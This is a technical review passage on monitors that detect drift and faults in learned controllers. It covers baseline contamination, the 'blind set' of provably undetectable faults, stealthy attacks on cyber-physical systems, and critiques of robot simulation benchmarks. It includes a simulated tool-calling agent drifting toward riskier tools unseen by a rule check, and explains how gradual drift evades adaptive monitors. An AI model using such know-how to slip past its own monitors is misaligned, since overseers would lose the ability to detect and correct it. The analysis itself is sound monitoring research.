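A monitor can compare each new score with an average of recent ones instead of moving a threshold. A baseline that averages the last 1,000 scores lags about 500 steps behind a steady drift. If the scores rise by 0.0001 standard deviations per step, the newest score exceeds the baseline by only about 0.05 standard deviations on average, however far the drift has gone. After a sudden fault, faulty data fill the window within 1,000 steps and the difference disappears. This absorption of faulty data into the baseline is called baseline contamination.

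In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) demonstrated the effect with a simulated agent that called tools to carry out delegated tasks. Over 250 steps, the agent's share of safe tools fell gradually from 75 to 15 per cent as moderate-risk tools replaced them. It never used a forbidden tool, so a rule-based check never fired. One monitor compared the agent's tool choices over a rolling 30-step window with the agent's own history. Its anomaly score peaked at 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by step 299, although the agent was still moving away from its original behaviour. Fernandez's alternative monitor kept a fixed record of the first 50 steps, and its score rose to 0.217 by the end.

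The two scores use different formulas, so their sizes can't be compared, and Fernandez reports no false-alarm rates for either monitor. The evidence for contamination is the 30 per cent fall from the peak in a single run with artificial drift. In two other scenarios the score fell by only 0.026 and 0.039. Fernandez also claims that the rolling score would approach zero in a long enough run, but doesn't show this. The lag calculation above suggests that it would instead settle at a steady value while the drift continued at a constant rate.

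A frozen baseline avoids contamination but also raises alarms after legitimate changes, such as a new tool or a repaired joint. Atarmla notes that testing against a fixed reference assumes every shift is a fault. Engineers who must accept some drift as harmless face a limit that applies to every possible monitor.

### The blind set

Suppose warming makes a distance sensor drift by up to v per step in either direction. The engineers know this drift is harmless, so they require the probability of a false alarm during the monitored period to be at most 5 per cent for any such drift.

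A faulty sensor can give readings that are statistically identical to those of a healthy one. Suppose warming pushes a healthy sensor's readings upwards at speed v. In a second sensor, a fault pushes the readings upwards at 2v, while warming pulls them downwards at v. Both sets of readings rise at v with the same random noise. Any rule that has at most a 5 per cent chance of firing on the healthy sensor therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of firing on the faulty one. Waiting longer does not help, because the readings remain indistinguishable.

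The same argument covers every fault that starts at zero and changes by at most 2v per step, even if its speed varies. Half of such a fault changes by at most v per step, so if harmless drift cancels one half, the other half looks exactly like harmless drift. Atarmla calls the faults that escape detection in this way the blind set, and proves that for drift up to speed v it contains exactly the faults up to speed 2v, however large they eventually become.

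The theorem assumes that the fault, the harmless drift and the noise add up in a single stream of readings, and that the noise has the same distribution whether or not there is a fault. It also assumes that the monitor must tolerate drift in both directions and of any total size. If warming could only push the readings upwards, the same argument would give a limit of v instead of 2v. If harmless drift never moved the readings by more than 1 in total, any fault that grew beyond 2 would leave the blind set. A thermometer would also help, since the monitor could use it to predict the effect of warming and subtract it.

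The limit of 2v is also a worst case. A fault growing at 2v stays hidden only while harmless drift opposes it at its maximum rate, v. Without that drift, the readings move at 2v, faster than any drift the monitor has to tolerate, so a detector can eventually fire. A fault growing at v or less stays hidden even without harmless drift, because it already looks like tolerated drift. Atarmla accepts that a detector may do better on average if opposing drift is rare, but argues that a safety certificate has to hold for every kind of drift it permits.

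Just outside the blind set, detection is possible but slow. Let d be the distance between the average path of the readings and the closest path that the monitor must tolerate, obtained by squaring the gaps at each step, adding them up, taking the square root and dividing by the standard deviation of the noise. For Gaussian noise, Atarmla proves that

probability of detection ≤ α + 2Φ(d/2) − 1,

where α is now the permitted probability of a false alarm over the whole period and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If v is 0.0001 and a fault grows at 0.0003 with no harmless drift, no rule can detect it with a probability above 18 per cent in the first 200 steps, or above 53 per cent in the first 500.

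A self-adjusting threshold can create its own blind set. Suppose supervisors regard any alarm rate between 4 and 6 per cent as normal. With η = 0.01, the threshold can then absorb any drift up to 0.0001 per step while the alarm rate stays within that range. If certification rules classify all such drift as normal and require every further check to tolerate it, faults up to 0.0002 per step become undetectable. Reducing η to 0.001 cuts both limits by a factor of ten, but a legitimate change of height 1 then causes 1,000 extra alarms instead of 100.

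This last result depends on both the update rule and the certification scheme. The threshold rises with the fault, so a supervisor who records the threshold would notice that it had moved by 10 standard deviations. That evidence is useless only if the scheme accepts harmless drift of unlimited size.

### Undetectable faults in control theory

An older theory describes faults that stay hidden even from a monitor that never adjusts itself. Control engineers call the prediction error of a machine's mathematical model the "residual."

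*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012; journal article of the same title, 2013) analysed linear systems for which the monitor has an exact model. It defined a disturbance as undetectable if a normally operating system could give the same readings, which is essentially the definition used by Eriksson and colleagues. Such a disturbance can be more complex than a constant sensor offset. It can change the machine's internal state continuously while its effects cancel out at the sensors at every moment. Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed one that destabilises a small model power grid and another that steals water from a reservoir in a model supply network.

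A monitor can send the machine a known test signal and check the response. This exposes a simple attack that replays old sensor recordings, but Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that it does not expose such a disturbance in the worst case, where the attacker knows the whole system. In a linear system, the test signal adds the same amount to the readings of the disturbed machine and the normal one, so identical readings stay identical. The effects of accidental faults on the readings will rarely cancel out so precisely, and the proof does not carry over directly to learned world models, which are usually nonlinear.

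Nyberg, in *Criterions for Detectability and Strong Detectability of Faults in Linear Systems*, calls an ordinary fault detectable if some residual reacts to it but not to any disturbance that the monitor has to ignore. For example, a heavier load and a worn bearing may slow a motor in the same way. If speed is the only measurement, a monitor that must ignore changes in load cannot detect the worn bearing. In control theory, this ambiguity comes from the machine and its sensors. Atarmla's theorem rests on the same kind of ambiguity, but there it comes from the engineers' choice of what drift to tolerate.

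Nyberg also describes "weakly detectable" faults, which persist but produce only a short pulse in the residual. In one example, a disturbance affects two sensors equally, so only the difference between their readings is unaffected. A constant fault of size 1 makes this difference jump to 1 and then decay as e^(−3t), leaving 5 per cent after one unit of time. The pulse resembles the burst of alarms from a self-adjusting threshold, but it comes from the machine's own dynamics, so freezing the threshold would not prevent it.

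### Does the theory explain Hong's simulation?

Atarmla presents Hong's simulation, in which robots fell before any detector fired, as an example of the blind set. It also argues that the evidence budget explains the sharp limit Hong found between slow drift that passed unnoticed and faster drift that set off the alarm. Hong's detectors do not fit either explanation well.

Hong's main detector smooths recent prediction errors and compares them with a baseline recorded before the drift began. The other two types of detector also use fixed baselines. None of them changes its threshold after an alarm, so the gain η, the limit of δ/η on the number of extra alarms, and the slope of η(1−α) do not apply. Hong also calibrated the detectors on data without drift and did not require them to tolerate any drift. With zero tolerated drift, Atarmla's blind set contains no faults, so the theorem cannot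 explain the falls or why Hong's detectors missed drift that swung back and forth.

The timing of the falls also counts against Atarmla's reading. A fault in the blind set stays hidden however long the monitor runs, but in Hong's simulation the detectors were just too slow. Moderate drift made the robot fall after about 25 to 30 steps, while the detectors needed about 50. Very strong drift set off the alarm in time. Lorden's bound addresses whether a better detector could have fired within 25 steps, which depends on how much evidence the errors contained.

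The sharp limit also has a simpler explanation. With a fixed baseline, drift may go unnoticed because the episode ends before the drift grows large enough to detect. Atarmla places the limit at the slope where the alarm becomes permanent, but the sharp transition in its own simulations occurs at much lower slopes. A second detector that monitored the alarm rate went from missing almost all faults that grew to 4 standard deviations to catching every one, all at slopes below one twenty-fifth of that limit.

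Longer episodes could help show which explanation is right. If detection depends on the size of the drift, a fixed-baseline detector should catch slower drift in longer episodes. If it depends on speed, as it does for a self-adjusting threshold, the limit should hardly change. All of Hong's episodes allowed at most 700 steps after the drift began, so the published results are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

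## The simulation in which robots fell before any alarm

In a March 2026 preprint, Hong measured how fast a simulated robot's sensor readings must drift before a prediction-error monitor raises an alarm. Each of the four robots had a fairly sharp threshold, but one, which hops on a single leg, often fell over before any detector fired, a failure called "collapse before awareness". Hong concludes that such failures cannot be monitored and that prediction error cannot reveal drift that swings back and forth. The simulation gives good evidence for the falls but much weaker evidence for either conclusion.

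### The robots, the drift and the detectors

Hong used four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with a front and a back leg, Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Ant has four. Hong trained a policy for each with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps by trial and error. PPO does not produce a world model, so Hong trained one separately, a neural network with three layers. The policy never used this model, so there was less reason to expect the two to fail in the same situations than in Domberg and Schildbach's agent, whose policy and world model were trained together.

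An episode lasted at most 1,000 steps. From step 300, Hong added a false offset to the velocity readings. The body and the ground stayed the same, but the policy and the world model received the shifted readings. In the linear version, the offset grew by ε per step, so n steps after the onset it was εn.

| Drift intensity ε | Offset after 25 steps | Offset after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.07 |
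| 0.002 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 35 |

In the periodic version the offset swung between +ε and −ε. Hong tested 16 values of ε, with 80 episodes for each condition.

Three families of detectors raised alarms based on the prediction errors. The main one, the Doubt Index, averages the error over a window of W steps and raises an alarm when this average is more than z standard deviations above its normal level. The second responds to the variance of the error, and the third compares the error with a high percentile of normal errors. Hong left out CUSUM because it raised false alarms in more than 95 per cent of cases without drift, although Mittag and colleagues expect it to suit gradual drift.

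### A sharp threshold, and a simple reason for it

For every detector and every body, the detection rate followed an S-shaped curve as the drift intensity ε increased. Slow drift rarely set off an alarm and fast drift nearly always did, with the transition confined to a small part of the range of ε. Hong calls the drift intensity at this transition ε*.

Hong's original hypothesis was that the world model alone determines ε*, through its noise floor. The experiments did not support this, because ε* moved when the detector's settings changed. Within each body, Hong described the movement by a power law:

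log ε* = a + α log z + β log W.

The constants a, α and β come from fitting the formula to the measured thresholds. The fit accounted for 89 to 97 per cent of the variation in log ε* within a body, but only 45 per cent when Hong used it across bodies. An engineer who has measured the threshold on one robot can therefore predict roughly how a different setting would change it, but not what the threshold would be on another robot.

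World models of three different sizes all gave an S-shaped curve. A model's normal mean squared error did not predict which bodies would have high or low thresholds. Smaller normal errors should make a fault stand out more, but the threshold also depends on how strongly the error responds to the offset, and this response differed between bodies. Hong recommends measuring it on each machine before relying on a monitor.

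The existence and sharpness of the threshold, which Hong still regards as properties of the world model, have a simpler explanation. Any noisy signal that grows with the drift would produce much the same curve, with or without a learned model. Suppose that a score rises in proportion to the offset, with random noise of one standard deviation, and that a detector checks it once, at the end of the episode, and fires if the score exceeds 4. The detector fires in 10 per cent of episodes if the drift has raised the score by 2.7, and in 90 per cent if the drift has raised it by 5.3. The second drift is only about twice as fast as the first, a difference that looks like a sharp jump on a scale that runs from ε = 0.0001 to 0.05 and beyond.

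The power law also has a simple source. If the score grows in proportion to ε, doubling z doubles ε*, so the exponent α is 1. If the score is a squared error that grows in proportion to ε², α is 1/2. Hong instead interprets α as a measure of how often the world model makes very large errors in normal operation. That may also affect the exponent, but the fit cannot separate the two effects.

### False alarms in Walker2d

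In Walker2d, the detectors fired in 12 to 44 per cent of episodes with almost no drift. If these false alarms came at a constant rate over the 700 steps after the onset, a detector would raise one every 1,200 to 5,500 steps. A Walker2d step lasts 0.008 seconds, so that is one false alarm every 10 to 44 seconds of walking.

Hong corrected the detection rates with the formula

corrected rate = (raw rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate),

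with negative results set to zero. At a false-alarm rate of 44 per cent, a raw detection rate of 50 per cent corresponds to a corrected rate of only 11 per cent. A corrected rate of 50 per cent requires a raw rate of 72 per cent.

After the correction, ε* was about 0.002 for every setting of the Doubt Index, and the power law explained only 36 per cent of the variation. Hong attributes the poor fit to the thresholds having become almost equal, which left little variation to explain. If so, changing the settings in Walker2d had mostly changed the number of false alarms, and the apparent power law there was largely a result of those false alarms.

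### When Hopper fell

At ε = 0.05, Hopper fell within about 25 steps of the onset, and no detector fired in any of the 80 episodes. Hong states that the detector would have needed about 50 steps, which gives a survival gap of about −25. If the episodes were independent, the true detection rate is at most 3.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

Stronger drift set off an alarm before the fall. This makes sense if the alarm needs an offset of a certain size. An alarm that takes 50 steps at ε = 0.05 goes off at an offset of 2.5, which drift reaches in 25 steps at ε = 0.1 and about 13 at ε = 0.2. The time to collapse shortens less, since Hong found that it stayed between 25 and 30 steps over the moderate range of drift. The alarm therefore starts to come before the fall somewhere above ε = 0.05.

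The outcomes differed among the four robot bodies. In HalfCheetah and Ant, weak drift caused neither an alarm nor a collapse, and stronger drift caused an alarm while the robot kept running. In Hopper, moderate drift caused a fall without an alarm, and very strong drift caused an alarm followed by a fall. Walker2d showed the problem only mildly.

HalfCheetah and Ant are steadier than the one-footed Hopper, and the simulator's rules also make their episodes less likely to end early. According to *Hopper*, a manual page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software library that supplies these robots, an episode ends by default when the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, or sinks below 0.7 metres. The foundation's *Walker2D* lets that robot tilt five times as far. Its *Ant* sets no tilt limit, so an Ant on its back still counts as healthy if the centre of its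 torso is at an acceptable height. Under the rules in its *Half Cheetah*, nothing the robot does can end the episode early.

| Body | Default rule for ending an episode early | Length of one step | Length of 700 steps | Collapse in Hong's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | None | 0.05 s | 35 s | None |
| Ant | Torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m | 0.05 s | 35 s | None |
| Walker2d | Torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt above 57° | 0.008 s | 5.6 s | Mild |
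| Hopper | Torso height below 0.7 m, or tilt above 11° | 0.008 s | 5.6 s | Severe |

Collapse is more severe in robots with stricter rules for ending an episode. A HalfCheetah that landed on its back and lay there would still complete its 1,000 steps, so its fall would not appear in a count of episodes that ended early. Some of the difference between "fragile" and robust bodies may therefore come from how the simulator defines failure.

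Differences in step length further complicate the comparison, because the same ε makes the sensors drift faster in some environments than in others. A drift of 0.05 per step amounts to 1 unit per second in HalfCheetah and Ant, but 6.25 units per second in Hopper and Walker2d.

Hopper's 25 steps last 0.2 seconds in real time. If Hong added the offset to the simulator's unscaled readings, the error in a velocity reading reached 1.25 metres or radians per second in that time. Hong's stated concern was slow wear, but the clearest case of collapse before awareness is closer to a sudden sensor fault. The count of 25 also depends on the step length, which is adjustable. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends steps of 0.01 to 0.1 seconds for robots that users add themselves, which would put between 2 and 20 steps in 0.2 seconds.

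### Falls that the drift did not cause

Hopper fell in about half of the episodes even when the drift was close to zero. A fall at weak drift is therefore often an ordinary failure of the policy, which a monitor for sensor drift could not have warned of. Hong reports that Hopper collapses at nearly all drift intensities, and those collapses include falls of this kind.

The objection is weak at ε = 0.05. If ordinary falls occurred at a constant rate and half of the robots fell within 700 steps, only about 2.4 per cent would fall in any 25 steps. Ordinary falls therefore cannot explain why Hopper regularly fell so soon after the onset, and the drift almost certainly caused most of those falls. At weak drift, researchers would need to subtract the ordinary falls, much as Hong subtracted the false alarms in Walker2d. If 75 per cent of robots fell under some weak drift and 50 per cent fell without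 it, the drift would have brought down half of the robots that would otherwise have stayed up.

### The delay of 50 steps

The other half of the survival gap, the detection delay of about 50 steps, is harder to interpret. Hong averaged the delay over the episodes in which a detector fired. No detector fired at ε = 0.05, so the delay cannot have been measured at that intensity.

Averaging this way also distorts the delay when some robots fall before the alarm. Suppose a detector is equally likely to fire at any time between 10 and 90 steps after the onset if the robot stays up. Its average delay would be 50 steps. But if every robot falls at step 25, the detector fires in only 19 per cent of episodes, and its average delay drops to 17.5 steps because the falls prevent all the later alarms.

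A 50-step delay makes sense for a detector that smooths the error over about 50 steps. It makes less sense for one with a short window, and Hong does not explain why it should apply there. The variance and percentile detectors do not smooth the error this way, so in principle they could respond to a large error within a few steps. They raised no alarm at ε = 0.05, which suggests that the errors were still small when the robot fell, rather than that every detector needs 50 steps.

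The simulator's default rules may have kept the errors small. In Domberg and Schildbach's simulation of a two-legged figure, the prediction error rose at each fall. Hopper's episode ends at a tilt of 11 degrees, before most of the fall, so the detector would miss any such rise. An alarm during the fall would not have saved the robot, but it would have shown how late the detector was. The Farama Foundation provides a setting that keeps the simulation running after a fall. With it, researchers could measure the time between the fall and the alarm in the same episode, instead of comparing averages from different sets of episodes.

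### Why a slow offset nearly cancels

A velocity reading that is wrong by 1.25 can make a robot fall yet barely raise the prediction error, because the world model receives the same faulty reading as the policy.

Let x(t) be the true readings at step t, δ(t) the offset and a(t) the action. The sensors report x(t) + δ(t). The world model f uses this report to predict the next one, and the monitor compares the prediction with x(t+1) + δ(t+1), which also contains the offset. The error is

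e(t+1) = f(x(t) + δ(t), a(t)) − x(t+1) − δ(t+1).

For a small offset, the model's prediction changes in proportion:

f(x(t) + δ(t), a(t)) ≈ f(x(t), a(t)) + Jδ(t).

J is the model's sensitivity to its input, a table of numbers (a matrix) that gives the change in each predicted reading per unit change in each current reading. Substituting this, and then adding and subtracting δ(t), gives

e(t+1) ≈ normal error + (J − I)δ(t) − [δ(t+1) − δ(t)].

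I is the identity matrix, which leaves δ(t) unchanged. The normal error is the one the model would have made on the true readings with the same action. The policy may well choose a different action because of the offset, but the model receives that action too, so the change in action adds no separate term.

The last term is the change in the offset during one step. Under linear drift it is always ε, however large the offset has become. The middle term depends on how much of the current reading the model carries into its prediction. If the model predicts that a single reading will stay the same apart from a correction for the action, J is 1 and the middle term vanishes, because the existing offset appears in both the prediction and the next reading.

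With ε = 0.05 and J = 1, the offset in Hopper's reading reaches 1.25 after 25 steps but adds only 0.05 to the prediction error. With J = 0.9, it adds 0.17. In both cases, the policy acts on the full 1.25. This difference between the offset in the policy's input and the error the monitor receives is a plausible cause of collapse before awareness, although Hong does not report J.

A step lasts 0.008 seconds in Hopper and 0.05 seconds in HalfCheetah. A velocity usually changes less over the shorter step, except when a foot strikes the ground, so a good model of Hopper should have a J closer to 1 than a good model of HalfCheetah. Offsets would then cancel more completely in Hopper, which could be one reason its detectors were late. A model can also become more accurate without its error becoming more sensitive to an offset, and this helps explain why accuracy did not predict ε*.

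The cancellation is rarely complete, because a model also uses velocities to predict positions. Over one Hopper step, a velocity reading that is 1.25 too high makes the predicted position about 0.01 too high, and the position sensor has no offset to match. The resulting error grows with the velocity offset and does not cancel, but it is small, and a monitor that averages over all eleven of Hopper's readings reduces its effect further. The derivation also fails for large offsets, because the network then receives inputs unlike its training data and its predictions may be wrong in ways that J does not describe.

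A sudden, constant offset with J = 1 is an extreme case of the weakly detectable faults that Nyberg describes. It produces an error only in the step when it appears.

### Is the failure really unmonitorable?

Hong concludes that no internal monitor can detect the drift before the collapse. The experiment covers three families of detectors, all of which use the same overall prediction error. Their failure is weak evidence that detectors using the individual readings would also fail.

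The cancellation occurs because the predictor takes the faulty reading as an input, and engineers can design predictors that don't. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) describes one for linear systems. It estimates what a suspect sensor should read from the commands and the readings of working sensors. The average difference between the estimate and the actual reading converges to the fault, so a constant offset remains detectable for as long as it lasts. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) gives conditions under which an error signal can also measure the size of an additive sensor fault in nonlinear systems. Neither method is guaranteed to work on a hopping robot, and one that converges slowly could still detect the fault too late. But they show that an offset missing from one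 kind of prediction error can still be found in the data.

Hopper's own readings offer an even simpler check. By default the robot has six velocity readings, and the Farama Foundation lists a matching position or angle for five of them. The exception is forward speed, because the simulator leaves the robot's forward position out of its readings. For the other five, a monitor can add up the reported velocities, multiply by the length of a step, and compare the result with the movement that the position readings show. With ε = 0.05, the two disagree after n steps by

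0.008 × 0.05 × (1 + 2 + … + n).

This comes to 0.03 after 12 steps and 0.13 after 25, in metres for the torso's height and in radians for an angle. The second figure is large compared with the 0.2-radian tilt that ends the episode. The check has its own errors, because velocities change within a step, particularly when the foot lands, and real position sensors are noisy. None of Hong's detectors makes this comparison, so the check's delay and false-alarm rate are unknown. If it fired before step 25 at an acceptable false-alarm rate, the falls would be an example of a detector being slower than necessary.

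The overall prediction error may also contain too little evidence for any detector to fire in time. According to a rough formula for slow drift from the theory of detection delay, independent Gaussian errors would have to drift by about 0.06 standard deviations per step for an ideal detector with one false alarm per 10,000 steps to fire within 25 steps. They would have moved by 1.5 standard deviations by the time of the fall. If Hopper's errors drifted more slowly, no rule applied to that one score could have been expected to fire in time, and only other readings or a different score would help; if they drifted faster, a better rule would have been enough. Researchers could find out which is true by measuring the slope of Hopper's error after the onset.

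The least likely explanation for the robots falling before any alarm is that the drift produced no evidence at all. Very strong drift of the same kind did set off the alarm, and the derivation predicts some error even at moderate drift. Hong recommends an outside monitor for fragile agents, which could be sensible even if "unmonitorable" is too strong a word.

### Is periodic drift invisible?

Hong found that no detector responded to the periodic drift at any intensity. Hong describes this as a basic property of world models, claiming that they treat a regular oscillation as noise, and warns that an attacker could exploit it.

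At the same ε, the linear drift grew much larger than the periodic drift, because ε is the growth per step in the linear version and the maximum offset in the periodic version. At ε = 0.01, the linear offset reaches 7.0 by the end of the episode, while the periodic offset never exceeds 0.01. The ratio of maximum offsets is 700 to 1 at every value of ε.

The periodic offset was small even compared with the baseline Hong used to count false alarms. For Walker2d, that baseline was linear drift at ε = 0.0001, which Hong treated as practically no drift. Its offset reaches 0.07, seven times the peak of the periodic drift at ε = 0.01. According to the Farama Foundation, the default starting velocities in HalfCheetah vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times that peak.

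The error formula allows a fairer comparison. The table gives the largest contribution of each drift to the error in a single reading, for an invented oscillation that repeats every 100 steps.

| Sensitivity J | Linear drift, ε = 0.01, final offset 7.0 | Periodic drift, peak 0.01 | Periodic drift, peak 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.0012 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.005 | 3.5 |
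| 0 | 7.0 | 0.01 | 7.0 |

At equal size, the periodic drift produces at least as much error as the linear drift. With J = 1 it produces far more, because its offset changes faster from step to step. A very slow oscillation would change less, but the middle term would still contribute unless J was 1.

Hong supports the claim with a frequency analysis of the errors in HalfCheetah at ε = 0.01. The linear drift raised the power of the error signal to 201.6 times its normal value, while the periodic drift left it at 0.8 times. These figures fit the table. For any J noticeably below 1, the linear drift contributes hundreds of times as much error as the small periodic one. The size of the offsets is enough to explain the result, even if the detector is not especially insensitive to oscillation.

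Although the oscillating offset averages out to zero, it raises the squared error in both halves of each cycle, because squaring counts negative and positive deviations alike. The world model's training ended before the drift began, so it cannot have learned to absorb the oscillation, as Hong suggests it did.

Small oscillations are nevertheless hard to detect from squared errors. If the drift adds an oscillation to the error in one reading, with a peak of 0.3 standard deviations of the normal noise, the mean squared error of that reading rises by 4.5 per cent. If HalfCheetah's other 16 readings are unaffected and equally noisy, the average over all of them rises by less than 0.3 per cent. All three of Hong's detector families work from a single error score like this average, so their agreement does not rule out an oscillation in the individual errors.

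A detector that keeps the sign of the error and knows the frequency and timing of the oscillation would do better. An oscillation with a peak of b standard deviations provides an average of b²/4 units of evidence per step. For b = 0.3 and one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the simple formula for detection delay gives about 410 steps, which fits within the 700 steps of drift. For b = 0.1, it gives about 3,700 steps. A small enough oscillation would therefore go undetected in an episode of this length, as would a small enough offset of any other shape.

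Hong's experiment shows that oscillations with a very small peak do not set off these detectors. To test the wider claim, an experiment would need to give both drifts the same peak or average size.

### Replications and code

Hong promised to release the code on publication. By early October 2026, no code, revised version or independent replication seems to have appeared. Atarmla cites the results but does not repeat the simulation.

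Hong acknowledges several limits to the study. All four robots used readings from their own bodies, and none used a camera. The drift was an artificial offset added to individual readings, and real sensors may degrade in more complicated ways. The world models were simple networks, but many newer agents use models with a memory of earlier steps, and those models might respond differently to an offset.

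A replication could resolve most of the open questions with little effort. It would need a Hopper policy that rarely falls without drift, a condition with exactly zero drift, and episodes that continue after a fall. Recording the error in each reading separately would also show how much of the offset cancels, and whether a detector using the individual readings could fire within the first 25 steps.

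## How late alarms come in other tests of learned controllers

Hong's simulation covered four robots, one kind of sensor fault, and detectors that all used the same overall prediction error. Other researchers have timed alarms with different machines, faults and signals. Some inject a fault at a known step, so they can measure the detection delay exactly. Others let a robot attempt a task until it fails on its own, so someone has to judge when the failure began.

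### Nine faults in a simulated lander

Mittag and colleagues demonstrated their benchmark on LunarLander, a simulation in which a trained policy lands a small spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none. They trained eight detectors on 30 recordings of normal flight, then tested them on 20 recordings of each of nine faults. The detectors receive eight readings, including position, velocity and tilt. Each recording lasts up to 500 steps and the faults start at step 166, which leaves up to 334 steps for an alarm.

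Four faults were easy to detect: added sensor noise, readings that dropped to zero, readings shuffled in time, and readings that suddenly jumped to a new range. For each, the quickest detector fired within one step on average. The other five faults took much longer to detect. For each fault, the table compares the detector that best separated it from normal flight with the one that fired soonest.

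AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures separation as the probability that a score from a faulty flight ranks above a normal one, with 0.5 for guessing. Here the normal scores come from the same stretch of a fault-free flight.

| Fault | Best separation (AUROC) | Its mean delay (steps) | Soonest alarm (AUROC) | Its mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine command sticks | Density estimate (0.92) | 45 | Distance from normal mean (0.89) | 32 |
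| All movements suddenly too large | PEDM (0.93) | 297 | Time-series features (0.90) | 27 |
| Movements too large only while the main engine fires | PEDM (0.64) | 334 | CUSUM (0.47) | 146 |
| Movements grow too large over 200 steps | PEDM (0.87) | 326 | Time-series features (0.80) | 81 |
| Readings arrive up to 10 steps late | PEDM (0.70) | 323 | Time-series features (0.53) | 73 |

PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) is a prediction-error monitor. Several networks each make guesses at the next readings, and PEDM's score is the squared error of the closest guess. The time-series detector scores statistics computed over a rolling window.

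Mittag and colleagues count a flight without an alarm as a delay of 334 steps, so the averages mix late alarms with missing ones. PEDM's average of 334 for the main-engine fault means it practically never raised an alarm. For gradual drift, the shortfalls from 334 add up to only 158 steps across 20 flights, so no alarm can have come sooner than about 176 steps after the onset, when the drift had reached 88 per cent of its final size. The average of 297 for the sudden change could come from immediate alarms in two flights and almost none in the other 18, or from late alarms in all 20.

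Late readings are hard to detect for a different reason. Each is a real reading from normal flight and follows from the previous one as it normally would, but the engine command doesn't match. A detector that ignores commands therefore has almost nothing to detect, and PEDM can use only the small part of each movement that the engines caused in that step.

### Good separation with a late alarm

Across all nine faults, PEDM had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.874, and the longest average delay, 272 steps. The delay is long because PEDM's threshold is cautious, set at the highest score in a held-out set of normal flights. After the sudden change in movement size, most of PEDM's scores were higher than normal but still below that threshold.

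A lower threshold would help with some faults more than others. To catch 95 per cent of faulty steps, PEDM would have to fire on 17 per cent of normal steps in the case of the sudden change, 49 per cent for gradual drift, and about 85 to 88 per cent for the main-engine fault and the late readings. No threshold on single steps is usable in the last two cases, so a detector would have to add up weak evidence over many steps, which PEDM does not do.

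The short delays in the table need as much caution as the long ones, because a detector that is insensitive to a fault still fires eventually by chance. If each normal step has an independent 1 per cent chance of triggering an alarm, this way of measuring gives a mean delay of about 96 steps even with no fault. The published delays do not come with matching false-alarm rates. CUSUM's 146 steps for the main-engine fault, at an AUROC of 0.47, and the time-series detector's 73 steps for late readings, at 0.53, probably reflect chance alarms more than detection. The time-series detector's 27 steps for the sudden change is more convincing, because its scores also separated that fault well.

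AUROC does not measure lead time. Suppose one detector gives perfect scores during the first half of a fault and random scores during the second half, and another does the reverse. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but only the first can give an early warning.

A detector's measured performance also depends on which data count as normal. One detector in the benchmark measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared the steps after a fault with the steps before it in the same flight. But its scores also rose late in fault-free flights, and its average AUROC fell to 0.539 when the researchers compared the same steps across flights.

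The benchmark's measures don't include when the lander crashed, so the delays can't be converted into survival gaps. A survival gap would be meaningless for five of the nine faults, including the late readings, because Mittag and colleagues edited these faults into recordings of normal flights, and the policy never acted on the altered readings. The other four affected the live simulation and could have caused a crash.

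### Weak faults and a directed score

Li and colleagues tested whether theory can predict how visible a fault will be. They distorted a robot's commanded movements in 254 ways across three simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into place. For the weakest distortions, the plain size of the prediction error had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60. Values below 0.5 mean the error tended to be smaller with the fault than without it, as can happen when an actuator is weakened.

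Their directed score keeps only the parts of the error that such a distortion could produce. It matched or beat every alternative in all seven settings, and it led by 0.04 to 0.21 except where all the methods reached the ceiling. Detectors trained on labelled examples of the test faults competed with it only on the strongest distortions.

Li and colleagues derive a formula for the score's AUROC:

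AUROC ≈ Φ( λ / (2√(K + λ)) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and K is the number of independent ways the commands can go wrong. The evidence λ is the number of transitions in the window times the squared size of the fault's effect (in units of the model's normal error), divided by a correction for correlated errors.

An invented example shows why the plain error does so badly. Suppose the error has 200 dimensions, the fault shifts it by half a standard deviation in one direction, and a window contains 20 uncorrelated transitions. Then λ is 20 × 0.25 = 5. If a distortion can take four forms, K is 4 and the AUROC is 0.80. The plain squared error adds noise from all 200 dimensions at each of the 20 transitions, so K is effectively 4,000 and the AUROC falls to 0.52.

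For windows of 20 transitions, the measured AUROC was within 0.05 of the prediction for all 254 distortions. In a test of 13 distortions on a real robot arm, the measured and predicted values had a correlation of 0.84.

Those AUROC figures come from fixed-length windows and do not measure delay. To measure delay, Li and colleagues ran a generalised likelihood-ratio test on a continuous stream of data. At each transition, the test treats every earlier transition as a possible onset, computes the evidence gathered since each one, and raises an alarm if the largest value exceeds a threshold.

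At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the measured delays and those predicted from the accumulated evidence had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 in every task. Rank correlation compares only the order of the delays, so it would be just as high if every alarm took twice as long as predicted. The block-pushing task provides some evidence about absolute timing. Li and colleagues also tried faults in that task that drifted, faded or began midway, and the alarm never came later than predicted.

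Li and colleagues got the shortest delays by pooling 50 episodes with the same fault, as if 50 robots had the same miscalibrated actuator. In 86 of 90 such groups, the alarm came in time to correct the commands after the first block of five steps. According to their theory, pooling 50 episodes divides the delay by 50. A single robot could therefore need up to 50 blocks to gather the evidence that the group gathers in one, but an episode lasts only 12 blocks.

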